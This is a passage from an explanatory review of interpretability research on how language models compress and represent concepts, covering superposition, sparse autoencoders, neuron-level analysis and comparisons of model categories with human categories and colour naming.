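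The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) trained four models on data about helpful and harmless answers. They analyzed the models' representations with persistent homology, which links points within a certain distance of each other and records how clusters and loops form and vanish as that distance grows. By one such measure, the representations of three pre-trained models became more compressed, usually most strongly with the harmlessness data. The representations of Phi-3-mini, which had already learned to follow instructions, became less compressed.

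The three pre-trained models still refused only 2–3% of harmful requests, even though their representations had changed considerably. A test of refusals alone would have missed the change. But the shape of the representations doesn't show which concepts a model has gained or lost, so we can't tell from these studies whether preference training brings a model's concepts closer to human ones.

### Concept collapse

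The most extreme loss would be for a model to stop distinguishing between concepts altogether. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) deliberately caused this "concept collapse" to test whether they could detect it. They took example sentences for words related to "break", "cut", "run" and "play", and trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to treat all of these words as meaning "to go to an aquarium". They then compared its embeddings with an artificial arrangement in which all items are equally far apart. More aggressive training brought the embeddings closer to that arrangement.

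The study also looked at ordinary training, using 30 saved copies of OLMo-2-1B. Half came from pre-training and half from mid-training, a later stage in which the updates to the weights gradually shrink to zero. During pre-training, the arrangement of the words moved away from the untrained model's, but unevenly from one copy to the next. During mid-training, the arrangement varied while the updates were large and settled as they shrank. Ashoff and Rodu didn't report a collapse in this model or study training on preferences.

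Their method would also miss some important changes, because it compares the overall shape of two sets of embeddings and ignores which word lies where. If a model swapped the positions of the "cut" and "play" groups, the shape would stay the same.

### Distinctions that text rarely marks

Training is more likely to discard distinctions that matter to people but seldom affect the next word. It averages over all the text, so a distinction's value depends on how often it helps as well as how much. A distinction that supplies one bit of information about what comes next, but only in one sentence out of 10,000, contributes an average of 0.0001 bits per sentence. Another that supplies a tenth of a bit in one sentence out of ten contributes 0.01 bits, a hundred times as much, even if nobody cares about it.

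Li and colleagues studied the effect of frequency in a toy model simple enough to analyze mathematically. It learned to separate common classes first and rare ones last. Because it had fewer dimensions than classes, it represented the rare classes largely by reusing directions that were already strong. The compression phase disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for all of them. Something similar may happen in language models, which also have far fewer dimensions than tokens and see some tokens much more often than others. But the classes in the toy model stand for tokens, and moral or social distinctions may not behave the same way. Longer training may also let a model learn rare distinctions that it would miss in a shorter run.

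Some distinctions are missing from the text before training begins. Conklin points out that the internet is a partial record of what people know and think, and that it over-represents certain languages, communities, topics and periods. Medical notes can also leave out distinctions. A doctor may write "patient consented" both when a patient agreed to a procedure and when a patient merely didn't object, although the difference matters a great deal to doctors and patients. If nothing else in the text differs, training on those notes cannot teach a model to tell the two cases apart. Preference training could help only if raters see answers that treat the cases differently and know enough about the patients to choose between them.

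## How does a network store more concepts than it has neurons?

A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that takes in many numbers and puts out one. Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized open language model, has 14,336 neurons in the perceptron part of each of its 32 layers. Its training text mentions far more people, places, species and ideas than that, so no layer has enough neurons for each to have its own.

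A network can save some room by using neurons in combination. If it has one neuron for red things and another for cars, it doesn't need a separate one for red cars. It can also use a single neuron for all kinds of cars. But the explanation that has most influenced research is superposition, in which unrelated features share the same neurons. The theory comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

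### Features as directions

Imagine a layer with only two neurons, whose outputs we can plot as a point on a plane. If text about penguins activates only neuron 1 and text about mortgages only neuron 2, the two features are directions at right angles, and neither affects a reading of the other. A plane has no further direction at right angles to both. To add violins, the network has to accept some overlap, for instance by spacing the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

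| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 1 | 0 |
| Mortgages | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violins | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 now reacts to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The next layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. For a text about penguins alone, the activity is (1, 0). The reading for penguins is 1, and the reading for mortgages is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The reading for violins is also −0.5. These false signals are called interference. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct answer.

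If the text is about both penguins and mortgages, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which leaves both features at half their true strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel out and all three readings are 0.

Sharing therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and we measure error as the total squared difference between the true strengths and the readings. Two features at once give an error of 0.5 and three give an error of 3, so the average error is

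3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3

A network that kept penguins and mortgages at right angles and ignored violins would have an average error of p.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error when three features share | Error when violins are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Sharing is better when p is below about 0.46, and most things that text can mention are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks represented only the most important ones, at right angles to each other. They represented more features when the features were rare, in arrangements that included opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

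Features that share a space interfere less when the space has more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. The running sum that passes through Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers at each position, so the typical overlap would be 1/64, or 1.6%. But the false signals add up, and with 100 other features active at equal strength, the typical interference would be about 16%.

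The theory assumes that features combine by addition. Researchers at Anthropic, in Transformer Circuits Thread, considered addition more important than whether each feature occupies a single direction, since most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions. Such features may well exist. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a rabbit feature in vision models that spans a few dimensions, with the ears in one part of that space and the face in another.

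If superposition is common, a neuron's activity is a poor guide to a model's concepts. Penguins and violins might share a neuron only because they rarely appear in the same text, so the shared neuron wouldn't be evidence that the model treats them as similar.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find a model's concepts, researchers would then have to recover the separate directions from the mixture. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to do this. It describes the first network's activity using a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

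The autoencoder takes a list of activity x and calculates a strength for each dictionary entry, setting most of them to zero. It then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part, the sparsity penalty, discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once. Without it, the autoencoder could describe every text with thousands of weakly active entries, and none of them would need to have a clear meaning.

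The sum has the same form as in rate-distortion theory, with an error term and a penalty for detail, although the penalty here is not measured in bits. The autoencoder adds a second compression to the one performed by the model's training, and the researcher sets its severity by choosing λ and the size of the dictionary. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed number of active entries, but the researcher still has to choose that number. Neither the model's training to predict text nor the autoencoder's training to reconstruct activity directly rewards a match with human concepts.

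Early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained autoencoders on a small one-layer language model. A rater scored how well they could interpret the model's neurons and the dictionary entries the autoencoders learned, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for dictionary entries.

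But the reconstructions lose a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when researchers replace a language model's original activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert the drop in performance into computing power accurately, and guessed that autoencoders can still be useful. Whatever the exact figure, a dictionary could describe part of a model's activity clearly while omitting distinctions that the model relies on.

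### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one concept into several, which researchers call feature splitting. An entry for mathematics in a small dictionary might become separate entries for algebra and geometry in a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three. The first was mainly for the letters, the second for the digits, and the third for passages that encoded ordinary text.

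Splitting can still match human concepts, since people also use both "bird" and "robin". But we can't determine how many bird concepts a model has by counting entries. A researcher might find one bird entry in a small dictionary and twelve in a large one for the same model.

Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose a model represents a robin with a "bird" direction, and a penguin with the same "bird" direction plus a "penguin" direction at right angles. An autoencoder could describe the penguin with two entries at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It could also learn a single entry that points halfway between the two directions. At strength 1.41, that entry reconstructs the penguin just as accurately with a smaller penalty. The "bird" entry then fires for robins but must not fire for penguins, because the penguin entry already includes the "bird" direction.

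The model represents penguins as birds, but the autoencoder leaves them out of the first entry, which fires for robins, sparrows and ostriches. A researcher who saw this would probably label the entry "bird" and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't count penguins as birds.

Chanin and colleagues found this in real models in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied words' first letters, which are never in doubt, and used probes to find where the models represented each letter. One dictionary entry seemed to detect words beginning with S but failed to fire for "short", while an entry specific to "short" fired instead and carried the information about its first letter. They confirmed the pattern across hundreds of autoencoders and found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it. They also showed that the pressure for sparsity causes absorption whenever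 one feature implies another, as "penguin" implies "bird". Many human concepts have this structure, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to spelling.

Another hope was that a large enough dictionary would reveal a model's basic units of meaning. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They first inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some only replaced entries that the smaller dictionary already had, but others improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a new autoencoder on the entries of an existing dictionary and found that many of them broke down further. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

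The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the entries of the large ones were not basic. This is strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the list of a model's concepts. A model may still have basic units that another method could find.

A convincing feature may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, probes and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. Text is full of patterns, and some of them survive in the activity of a network that has learned nothing. Comparing a trained model with a random one can help show which features come from training.

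### The case for studying neurons directly

Nick Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped write the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which gave an early example of superposition. An image classifier called InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature in a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads the car feature back out of that combination of neurons, so the feature was never stored there.

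Another well-known neuron in the network responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata traced this to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata also retrained the classifier with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but 99–100% of those in the retrained version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they take on unrelated things. Compression into broader categories is much closer to the way people form concepts, because the things that share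 a neuron have something in common.

For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, which counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata suggests that many odd combinations arise because neurons branch out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

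A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small perceptrons, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, though this average may hide the loss of distinctions that matter to people but rarely help prediction. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, but some are genuinely polysemantic, according to the paper.

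inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share kept was about 18%, not 7.8%, once inneratom-ai counted an expert that is always on. These results don't show that individual neurons lack clear meanings. They do show that explaining how a large model processes even one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

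Researchers have also tested what neurons contribute. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the running sum, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these lists with the J-lens, a way to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to see what changed.

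They answered three common objections to studying neurons:

- **Neurons fire for unrelated things.** In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- **Meanings change between layers.** A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

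One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it matters whether researchers look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. It is active for questions about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John". An automated description based on when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

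The result of 1% or less is therefore compatible with many neurons responding to unrelated topics. It measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, so the two figures don't directly confirm each other, but both suggest that neurons are more useful for interpretation than the 2023 scores implied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoders do.

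Other researchers doubted that this changes much. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

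Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the running sum but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Compression is also more necessary in the running sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons across all the layers write to the same 4,096 numbers, so their outputs have to overlap. If Linsefors is right, dictionaries remain useful for studying the running sum even if researchers can read neurons without them.

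### Why a label may not fit

Researchers usually label a neuron or dictionary entry by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. Often a language model writes the description. Strong activations mostly come from clear examples, so the label may fit those and be wrong near the edges. Here are some invented activations for a neuron that a researcher might label "bird":

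| Subject of the text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Robin | 9 |
| Sparrow | 8 |
| Ostrich | 5 |
| Bat | 4 |
| Penguin | 3 |
| Aeroplane | 1 |

The examples that activate the neuron most strongly are all birds. But any threshold low enough to include penguins also includes bats, so the neuron alone can't reproduce the human boundary between birds and other animals. It might be closer to a detector for small flying animals, or the model might combine it with other neurons that separate bats from birds.

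Weak activations change the apparent meaning of real neurons too. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. It also often fires when the next word is "boat", a pattern that a labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Ignoring weak activations would make the neuron's meaning clearer, but might remove the unusual cases where a model's concept differs from the human one.

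The tests researchers use to check labels can miss these differences. Using their written descriptions of neurons, Tigges and colleagues could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. But as with probes, a good test of a "bird" label needs near misses, such as bats, kites and the basketball player Larry Bird, and random passages rarely contain them. In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions captured much, but not all, of what the neurons did.

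testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the descriptions were tested on, and proposes trying gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A label that holds for ordinary text may fail on these, and unusual situations are where people most need to know what a model will do.

Practical tests also show a gap between neurons and human categories. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a classifier learns from the labels where people draw the line between harmful and harmless text. Neurons form during training that mostly rewards predicting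 the next word, so a neuron may respond to things that no human category groups together. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to both a password cracker and an evangelist.

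## Do language models sort things into the same categories as people?

Researchers can test whether a model groups things as people do by clustering its embeddings of words that people have already sorted into categories. Shani and colleagues did this with more than 40 models and concluded that models draw roughly the same category boundaries as people, but poorly capture how typical an item is of its category and compress meaning more aggressively than people do. Their results on boundaries and typicality are informative, despite some inconsistencies in the paper. Their claim about compression is much weaker because the scoring gives the models' categories a built-in advantage.

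### The words and the models

The human data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit, furniture and clothing. They come from studies by Rosch in 1973 (48 items) and 1975 (552 items) and by McCloskey and Glucksberg in 1978 (449 items).

Some items are doubtful members of their categories. The 1973 list of birds includes the bat, and the 1978 list of clothing includes the bandaid. A model that separated the bat from the robin would score lower, although most people would separate them too. People sorting the same words probably wouldn't reproduce the lists exactly, so we shouldn't expect a model to.

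The models range from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters. Most are decoders, the type behind chatbots, which predict each token from the text before it. These include Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral models. The study also covers encoders such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word, and the text encoders from two versions of CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with captions. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods, produce only static embeddings.

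The first version of the study used only static embeddings. One objection was that a model passes these embeddings through dozens of layers, so a poor match at the input might reveal little about the concepts it computes later. The final version adds contextual embeddings, which the researchers obtained by placing each word in a controlled set of prompts and reading the model's activity at different layers. Changing the prompts made little difference.

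### Agreement about boundaries

For each model, the researchers used k-means to divide the embeddings into groups and compared these with the human categories. Their main score was adjusted mutual information. It starts from the number of bits that a word's group in the model gives about its human category. Even random groups give a few bits by luck, so the score corrects for chance:

adjusted mutual information = (shared information − amount expected by chance) ÷ (highest possible amount − amount expected by chance)

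Perfect agreement scores 1, and random groups score 0 on average. Suppose there are four birds and four mammals, and the model's two groups match them except that one bird and one mammal have swapped places. Knowing an animal's group then gives 0.189 bits about whether it is a bird, out of a possible 1 bit. Random groups of four would give 0.115 bits on average, so the score is

(0.189 − 0.115) ÷ (1 − 0.115) = 0.08

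Six of the eight animals are in the right group, but the score is close to zero because random groups of four do about as well fairly often. Luck matters less with more items and more categories. For 552 items in ten equal categories, a score of 0.55 would mean that roughly 78% of the items were in the right group, if the mistakes were spread evenly across the other nine.

Agreement was about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, an encoder with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, higher than decoders 200 times its size. This is good evidence that distances inside language models reflect many of the boundaries people draw. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the human categories to choose each model's best layer.

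Static embeddings did much worse. In the appendix, BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three sets of words, and most decoders score below 0.1. Phi-4 scores 0.001 on Rosch's 552 items, about what random grouping would score. These scores are well below the 0.45 in the main text. The same table lists negative values for normalised mutual information, a related score that isn't corrected for chance and can't fall below zero. The table therefore contains an error, and its exact numbers may be unreliable.

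The objection to the paper's first version was right that the input table is a poor guide to how a model groups things. The final version answers it on category boundaries by showing that the later layers match human categories much better.

Encoders agreed with people better than decoders did, but this could be because the two usually learn from different texts. The researchers therefore compared a few model families that they could match on training data, and the encoders still did better. They suggest that understanding language and generating it may need different kinds of representation.

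A simpler explanation is that a decoder's representation of "robin" has to help predict the next word, so its later layers may contain less about robins and more about what is likely to follow. An encoder trained to fill in missing words doesn't have to predict the next word, so its later layers may keep more information about the word itself.

The paper leaves out closed models, whose embeddings outsiders can't obtain, so it doesn't show whether the strongest current models would match people's categories better. Among the models it covers, size affected the match less than the type of model did.

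### Typicality

The researchers tested the structure within categories by checking whether typical items, such as the robin among birds, lie closer to their category's name than atypical ones do. They measured this with the rank correlation between an item's closeness to the name and people's ratings of how typical it is.

Most of the correlations were weak. With static embeddings and Rosch's 1975 ratings, the correlation was below 0.2 for 27 of 33 models, and the best decoders reached only 0.16. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because the students who rated the items for Rosch agreed closely with each other.

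The models that did best were mostly old or small. Word2Vec scored 0.35, GloVe 0.33, the CLIP text encoders about 0.3 and BERT-large 0.28. This table shows how the results on boundaries and typicality differ for six models on Rosch's 1975 items:

| Model | Boundary score, static | Typicality, static | Typicality, layer with the best boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
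| T5-large | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Shani and colleagues say that the layers that best separate categories are systematically worse at representing typicality, and they infer that models have to trade one against the other. Their figures for the 1975 items don't show a consistent pattern. Of the 30 models with both measurements, 15 had a lower correlation at the layer with the best boundary score, 13 had a higher one and 2 stayed the same. The drop is large in some models, including BERT-large and CLIP.

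These results also don't show whether contextual embeddings represent typicality well, because the comparison uses the layer that best matches human category boundaries, and another layer might match typicality better. The final version therefore answers the objection about static embeddings less fully for typicality than for boundaries.

Distance from the category's name also reflects differences in how people use the words, not only typicality. "Robin" and "bird" play different roles in sentences, and "furniture" differs from "chair" even in grammar, since we don't say "a furniture". The captions of the appendix tables describe another measure, the distance from the average of all the category's members. The two measures can disagree, because a robin could be close to the average bird but far from the word "bird".

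Many of the words are also ambiguous. "Robin" is a first name as well as a bird, and a static embedding combines the two meanings. Rosch's students rated the word under the heading "bird", so they knew which meaning was intended. Shani and colleagues counted word senses using the dictionary database WordNet and found a median of two per word, so at least half of the words they counted have more than one sense. "Saw" has 28 and "running" has 52. They nevertheless describe words with several meanings as very rare in their data.

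Another difficulty is that many items have no embedding of their own in the input table. The average item takes between 1.65 and 2.35 tokens, depending on the model, so the researchers had to combine the embeddings of the tokens that make up these items. They found no correlation between the number of tokens and the boundary scores, but that doesn't rule out an effect on typicality.

The weak correlations show that closeness to a category's name or centre is a poor guide to typicality in these models. A model might still represent typicality along a few directions that have little effect on overall distance, or use it when answering questions. Researchers could test this with probes, or by asking the model which birds someone is likely to see on a telephone wire.

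Shani and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from training models to predict text. Two of them, Shani and Jurafsky, have since worked with Zhang on a different training goal. *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models* explores training a model to predict a set of related words instead of a single next word.

### How the categories form during training

To see when human-like categories appear, the researchers analyzed 57 copies of OLMo-7B, an open model, saved during training. The earliest had trained for 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) and the last for 557,000 steps (about 2.5 trillion tokens).

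Agreement with human boundaries rose quickly from almost zero to about 0.45 by step 100,000, less than a fifth of the way through training, and then improved slowly. Between steps 100,000 and 500,000, the layer that agreed best with people moved from layer 29 to layer 23, closer to the middle of the network. Other measures, including effective rank, also changed quickly at first and then slowly. Scores fluctuated from one copy to the next, but the overall trend is clear.

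According to Shani and colleagues, the model at first relied on deep layers that mostly memorise, then came to organise its knowledge more efficiently. The layer whose clusters best match human categories changed during training, but that doesn't establish either part of this account. The best match could move for other reasons, such as the last layers becoming more specialised in predicting the next token. The result also comes from a single training run.

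The paper also interprets the early rise as a sign that models are biased towards compression over richness of meaning. But agreement with human boundaries kept improving during the slower phase, even if the model was also becoming more efficient. Tracking typicality across the same 57 copies would better test whether a model loses finer distinctions as it becomes more efficient.

### Do models compress more than people?

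Shani and colleagues claim that language models "aggressively compress". To support this, they scored each set of categories by its complexity plus β times its distortion, as in rate-distortion theory, with β set to 1 and lower scores being better. Human categories scored worse than k-means groups from the models' embeddings at every number of groups they tried. Groups from static embeddings scored best, followed by groups from contextual embeddings. They suggest that people keep apparently "inefficient" categories because these preserve nuance and help people adapt to different situations.

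The result depends on whether the score uses distances from a model or from people. The human categories are lists of words, with no positions in space. The paper defines distortion only with distances between a model's embeddings, and it describes no separate space for people, such as one based on their judgments of similarity. So it appears to score the human categories by how tightly their members cluster inside a model, although its chart doesn't identify which model was used for the human line.

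This gives the models' groups a built-in advantage. K-means searches for groups with the smallest total squared distance between items and centres, which the score counts as distortion. It therefore fits the models' groups, but not the human categories, to half of the test.

The eight points used earlier to illustrate rate-distortion theory show how large the effect can be. Suppose the points are animals arranged by size, with small birds at 0, 1 and 2, a bat at 3, an ostrich at 10, and large mammals at 11, 12 and 13. K-means separates the four small animals from the four large ones, so it groups the bat with the small birds and the ostrich with the large mammals.

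| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size: {0, 1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 13} | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Birds and mammals: {0, 1, 2, 10} and {3, 11, 12, 13} | 1 | 15.69 | 16.69 |

Both groupings keep 1 bit about the animals. The division into birds and mammals has a much worse total only because the animals are placed on the line by size alone. If we instead place egg-laying animals at 1 and the others at 0, the division into birds and mammals has no distortion and a total of 1. The division by size now has a total of 1.19, because each group contains one animal that differs from the other three. Neither result shows that people or the algorithm compress more, because each grouping has the lower total in the space that suits it.

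The advantage is especially clear for Rosch's 1975 items, which the paper uses in its main chart. Her ten categories have 50 to 60 members each, so their complexity is almost 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten groups. Ten k-means groups can't have noticeably higher complexity, and they will almost always have lower distortion. They would therefore score better than the human categories even if we replaced the model's embeddings with random numbers. To learn anything about the model, we would need to know how much larger the gap is with its real embeddings than with random ones.

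The paper's other measure of compression, the average entropy of a group, has a similar problem. It is higher when a group's members are more diverse, and k-means forms groups whose members lie close together, so human categories would probably score higher for that reason alone.

Some of the gap may still reflect a real difference between models and people. If a model's embeddings clustered exactly as people sort things, k-means would find the human categories and there would be no gap. But the boundary scores already show that the match is incomplete, without using the model's distances to judge both the model's categories and people's.

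A set of categories can lower its total by keeping fewer bits, which is compression, or by reducing distortion, which means losing less. A lower total therefore doesn't necessarily mean more compression. The claim that models compress more aggressively than people needs evidence that they keep fewer bits. In this study, the number of bits depends partly on how many groups k-means makes, and the researchers set that number, so a division into ten groups is their choice rather than a property of the models.

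The choice of β also matters, because its effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose we scale every embedding to a length of 1. The average squared distance to the centre is then at most 1, even if we put all 552 words into a single category. That category keeps 0 bits, so its total is at most 1. Ten equal categories keep 3.32 bits, so their total would be higher, and therefore worse, even if they had no distortion.

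The researchers varied β in an appendix and found that the balance between distortion and complexity changed less in encoders than in decoders. But they didn't repeat the comparison with human categories at those other values of β, so we don't know how much its result depends on setting β to 1.

Another finding in the appendix is that representations of Spanish, German, Italian and Russian words were more compressed than those of English words, most of all in small models. Shani and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data in those languages. A model that has seen little Russian may place many Russian words close together because it hasn't learned to tell them apart, so tight clusters can reflect poor learning rather than efficient concepts.

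A fairer comparison would judge both sets of categories by something outside the model's embeddings, such as how well they predict which animals lay eggs, fly or make good pets. The information bottleneck uses this kind of standard, and human categories can look efficient by it. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026), for example, treats efficient compression as the principle behind human semantic categories. People's categories may therefore serve people's purposes efficiently even if they are an inefficient summary of a model's embeddings.

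### Do compression scores predict ability?

Shani and colleagues also tested whether models with better totals are more capable. They compared the totals of 13 models with their results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. The correlation was −0.20, with a p-value of 0.508, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about half the time. (The main text prints this p-value as if it were a second correlation, "ρ=0.51".)

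By contrast, Conklin and colleagues found that how well a model compresses does predict its benchmark results. The two findings could both be correct, because Conklin and colleagues measured how much of the information in a model's representations of running text helps predict what comes next, while Shani and colleagues measured how tightly a few hundred words, mostly nouns, cluster around the centres of their groups. Skill at prediction matters for most benchmarks, but how tightly a model clusters its words for fruit or furniture may not.

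The sample is also too small to rule out a substantial relationship. With 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval around −0.20 runs from roughly −0.68 to 0.39, which includes a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to have better (lower) totals.

Differences in embedding scale could also hide a relationship. Llama-3.1-8B had the best total of the 13 models, at 1.32, and Gemma 2 9B had the worst, at 2.47, although Gemma did slightly better on MMLU. In the static tests, which used versions of the two models without instruction training, Gemma's groups also matched human categories better on all three sets of words. Llama's better total may mean only that its embeddings lie closer together, which would not affect its MMLU score.

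## Do language models divide up colour as human languages do?

Unlike fruit or furniture, colour has a standard of similarity that doesn't depend on a model's embeddings or the words under study. In the colour space CIELAB, three numbers describe a colour's lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

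The World Color Survey recorded how languages divide colour space by asking speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrialised societies, to name the same 330 coloured chips. The main terms in the simplest of these vocabularies cover only black, white and red, whereas English has eleven basic colour terms.

### Colour words as compression

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues used these records to test whether languages compress colour efficiently (*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, 2018). In their model, a speaker has one of the chips in mind and says a single word, and a listener has to work out the colour. Because perception is imprecise, the speaker's idea of the colour is a probability distribution centred on the chip, about as wide as a difference that people can comfortably see. When the listener hears "blue", they average the distributions for all the chips that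 the speaker might call blue, giving more weight to the more likely chips.

A vocabulary's complexity is the number of bits of information a word gives about which chip the speaker has in mind. Its accuracy is the number of bits the word gives about the colours in the speaker's cloud. Accuracy is higher when the listener's cloud is more like the speaker's.

Suppose there are only four hues, which form a circle in the order red, yellow, green and blue, and all four come up equally often. A speaker thinking of one hue gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of its two neighbours 1/4.

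| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Red and yellow / green and blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| Yellow and green / blue and red | 1 | 0.19 |
| Red and green / yellow and blue | 1 | 0 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.5 |

Every two-word vocabulary has a complexity of 1 bit, but words that cover neighbouring hues are more accurate. A word that covers both red and green is useless, because a listener who hears it still finds all four hues equally likely.

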